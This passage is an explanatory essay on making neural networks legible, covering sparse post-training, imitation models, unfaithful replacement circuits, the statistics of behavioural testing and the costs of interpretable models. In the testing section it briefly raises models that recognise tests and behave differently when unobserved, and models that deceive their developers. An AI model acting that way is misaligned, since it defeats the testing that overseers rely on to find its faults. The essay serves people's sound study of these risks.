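Refactoring would be more useful than building legible networks from scratch, because developers could apply it to the models they already have. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a trained model and removes most of the connections through which its attention mechanism moves information between words. The model's average error in predicting text stayed the same. That is encouraging, but refactoring code is meant to preserve every output, and a model with the same average error can still behave differently in rare cases.

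Another possible target, described by Anthropic, is the accidental connections that may form between features when many of them share a small space. These connections may be irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Removing them could leave a simpler network that shows the real mechanisms, but it is difficult to tell which connections are accidental.

Researchers can also leave the original network alone and train a simpler one to imitate it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translated each model's activity into the other's. They found the part of the sparse model that tracked whether a quotation mark was single or double, switched its activity from double to single, and translated the change back. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker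 effect.

Imitating an entire leading model in this way would take too much computing power. Gao and colleagues suggest imitating only its behaviour on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception. People would have to choose that subject in advance, as with the proxy tasks at Google DeepMind.

A simpler imitation of a network can also reach the same answers by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the type of replacement network that Anthropic used to trace the route from Dallas to Austin. In a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew, the replacement turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. In the Dallas example, this would be like replacing "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" with a direct link from Dallas to Austin. If somebody then changed the capital of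 Texas stored in the model, only the two-step version would correctly predict the model's new answer.

### Tests without a specification

Developers test a network's behaviour much as programmers test code, and both learn only about the cases they try. But programmers usually have a clearer idea of what counts as passing. For example, a function that charges a card should charge the right amount exactly once. Nobody can write down the correct reply to every question people might ask a chatbot, so developers test samples and often have another AI model judge the answers, though that model may share the tested model's mistakes.

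A program's structure also helps people choose tests. If the code bars children under 12 from an exit row, a tester can try ages 11 and 12 and be fairly confident about the rest, because the code treats every other age like one of these two. A network has no such visible boundary, and two requests that look alike to a person may lead to very different behaviour.

Developers who don't know the structure need a great many tests. If a model passes n tests chosen at random from ordinary use, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 passes, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures a day for a system that handles a billion requests a day. This calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks or situations that the tests never included. It also holds only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which isn't safe to assume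 of models that recognise tests. Barez and colleagues argue that neither training on human feedback nor *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is reliable against a model that deceives its developers.

Developers also have to repeat broad tests after every update, because retraining can have side effects anywhere in a network. Legibility could make these tests more effective, because a small, readable model can suggest tests for a larger one, provided the two solve the problem in similar ways. For example, by working out how their small model counted brackets, Gao and colleagues found a fault in ordinary models whose workings nobody had analyzed.

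### Does legibility pay the developer?

Restructuring a program usually saves work in the long run, because later changes are easier. Guide Labs makes a similar claim for legible models. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) proposes that developers could adjust named concepts instead of using thousands of safety training examples. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes finding the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for a bomb, and suppressing them while the model runs. That could be much faster and cheaper than another round of training.

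The evidence that adjusting concepts directly works better than simpler methods is mixed. The company tested whether it could make the model write about randomly chosen concepts, and combined scores for how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was. After the main training run, direct adjustment scored 1.02 out of 2, while asking for the concepts in the prompt scored 1.16. Further training, including practice at responding to such adjustments, raised the score for direct adjustment to 1.15, about what prompting had scored before that training. Direct adjustment could still be more useful for suppressing concepts, since users can try to persuade a model to ignore its instructions but can't change its internals.

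The savings also have less time to build up than in software. The team that refactored Windows could expect Microsoft to use the result for years, while an AI company may replace its model within months. Suppose training a model costs $500 million, making it legible adds 2%, or $10 million, and legibility saves $200,000 on each repair. To break even, the company has to make 50 repairs before it replaces the model. With OpenAI's sparse method, which multiplies the cost by at least 100, the extra expense would be at least $49.5 billion, and no plausible number of repairs would cover it. A concept library that the company could reuse for several generations of models would improve these figures.

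AI developers can usually retrain a model without understanding it, so making models easier to understand saves them money mainly on faults they have already noticed. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances costs them nothing until it appears, and finding it early may delay a profitable release. Users and the public would benefit most from finding such faults, but they don't decide how developers train models.
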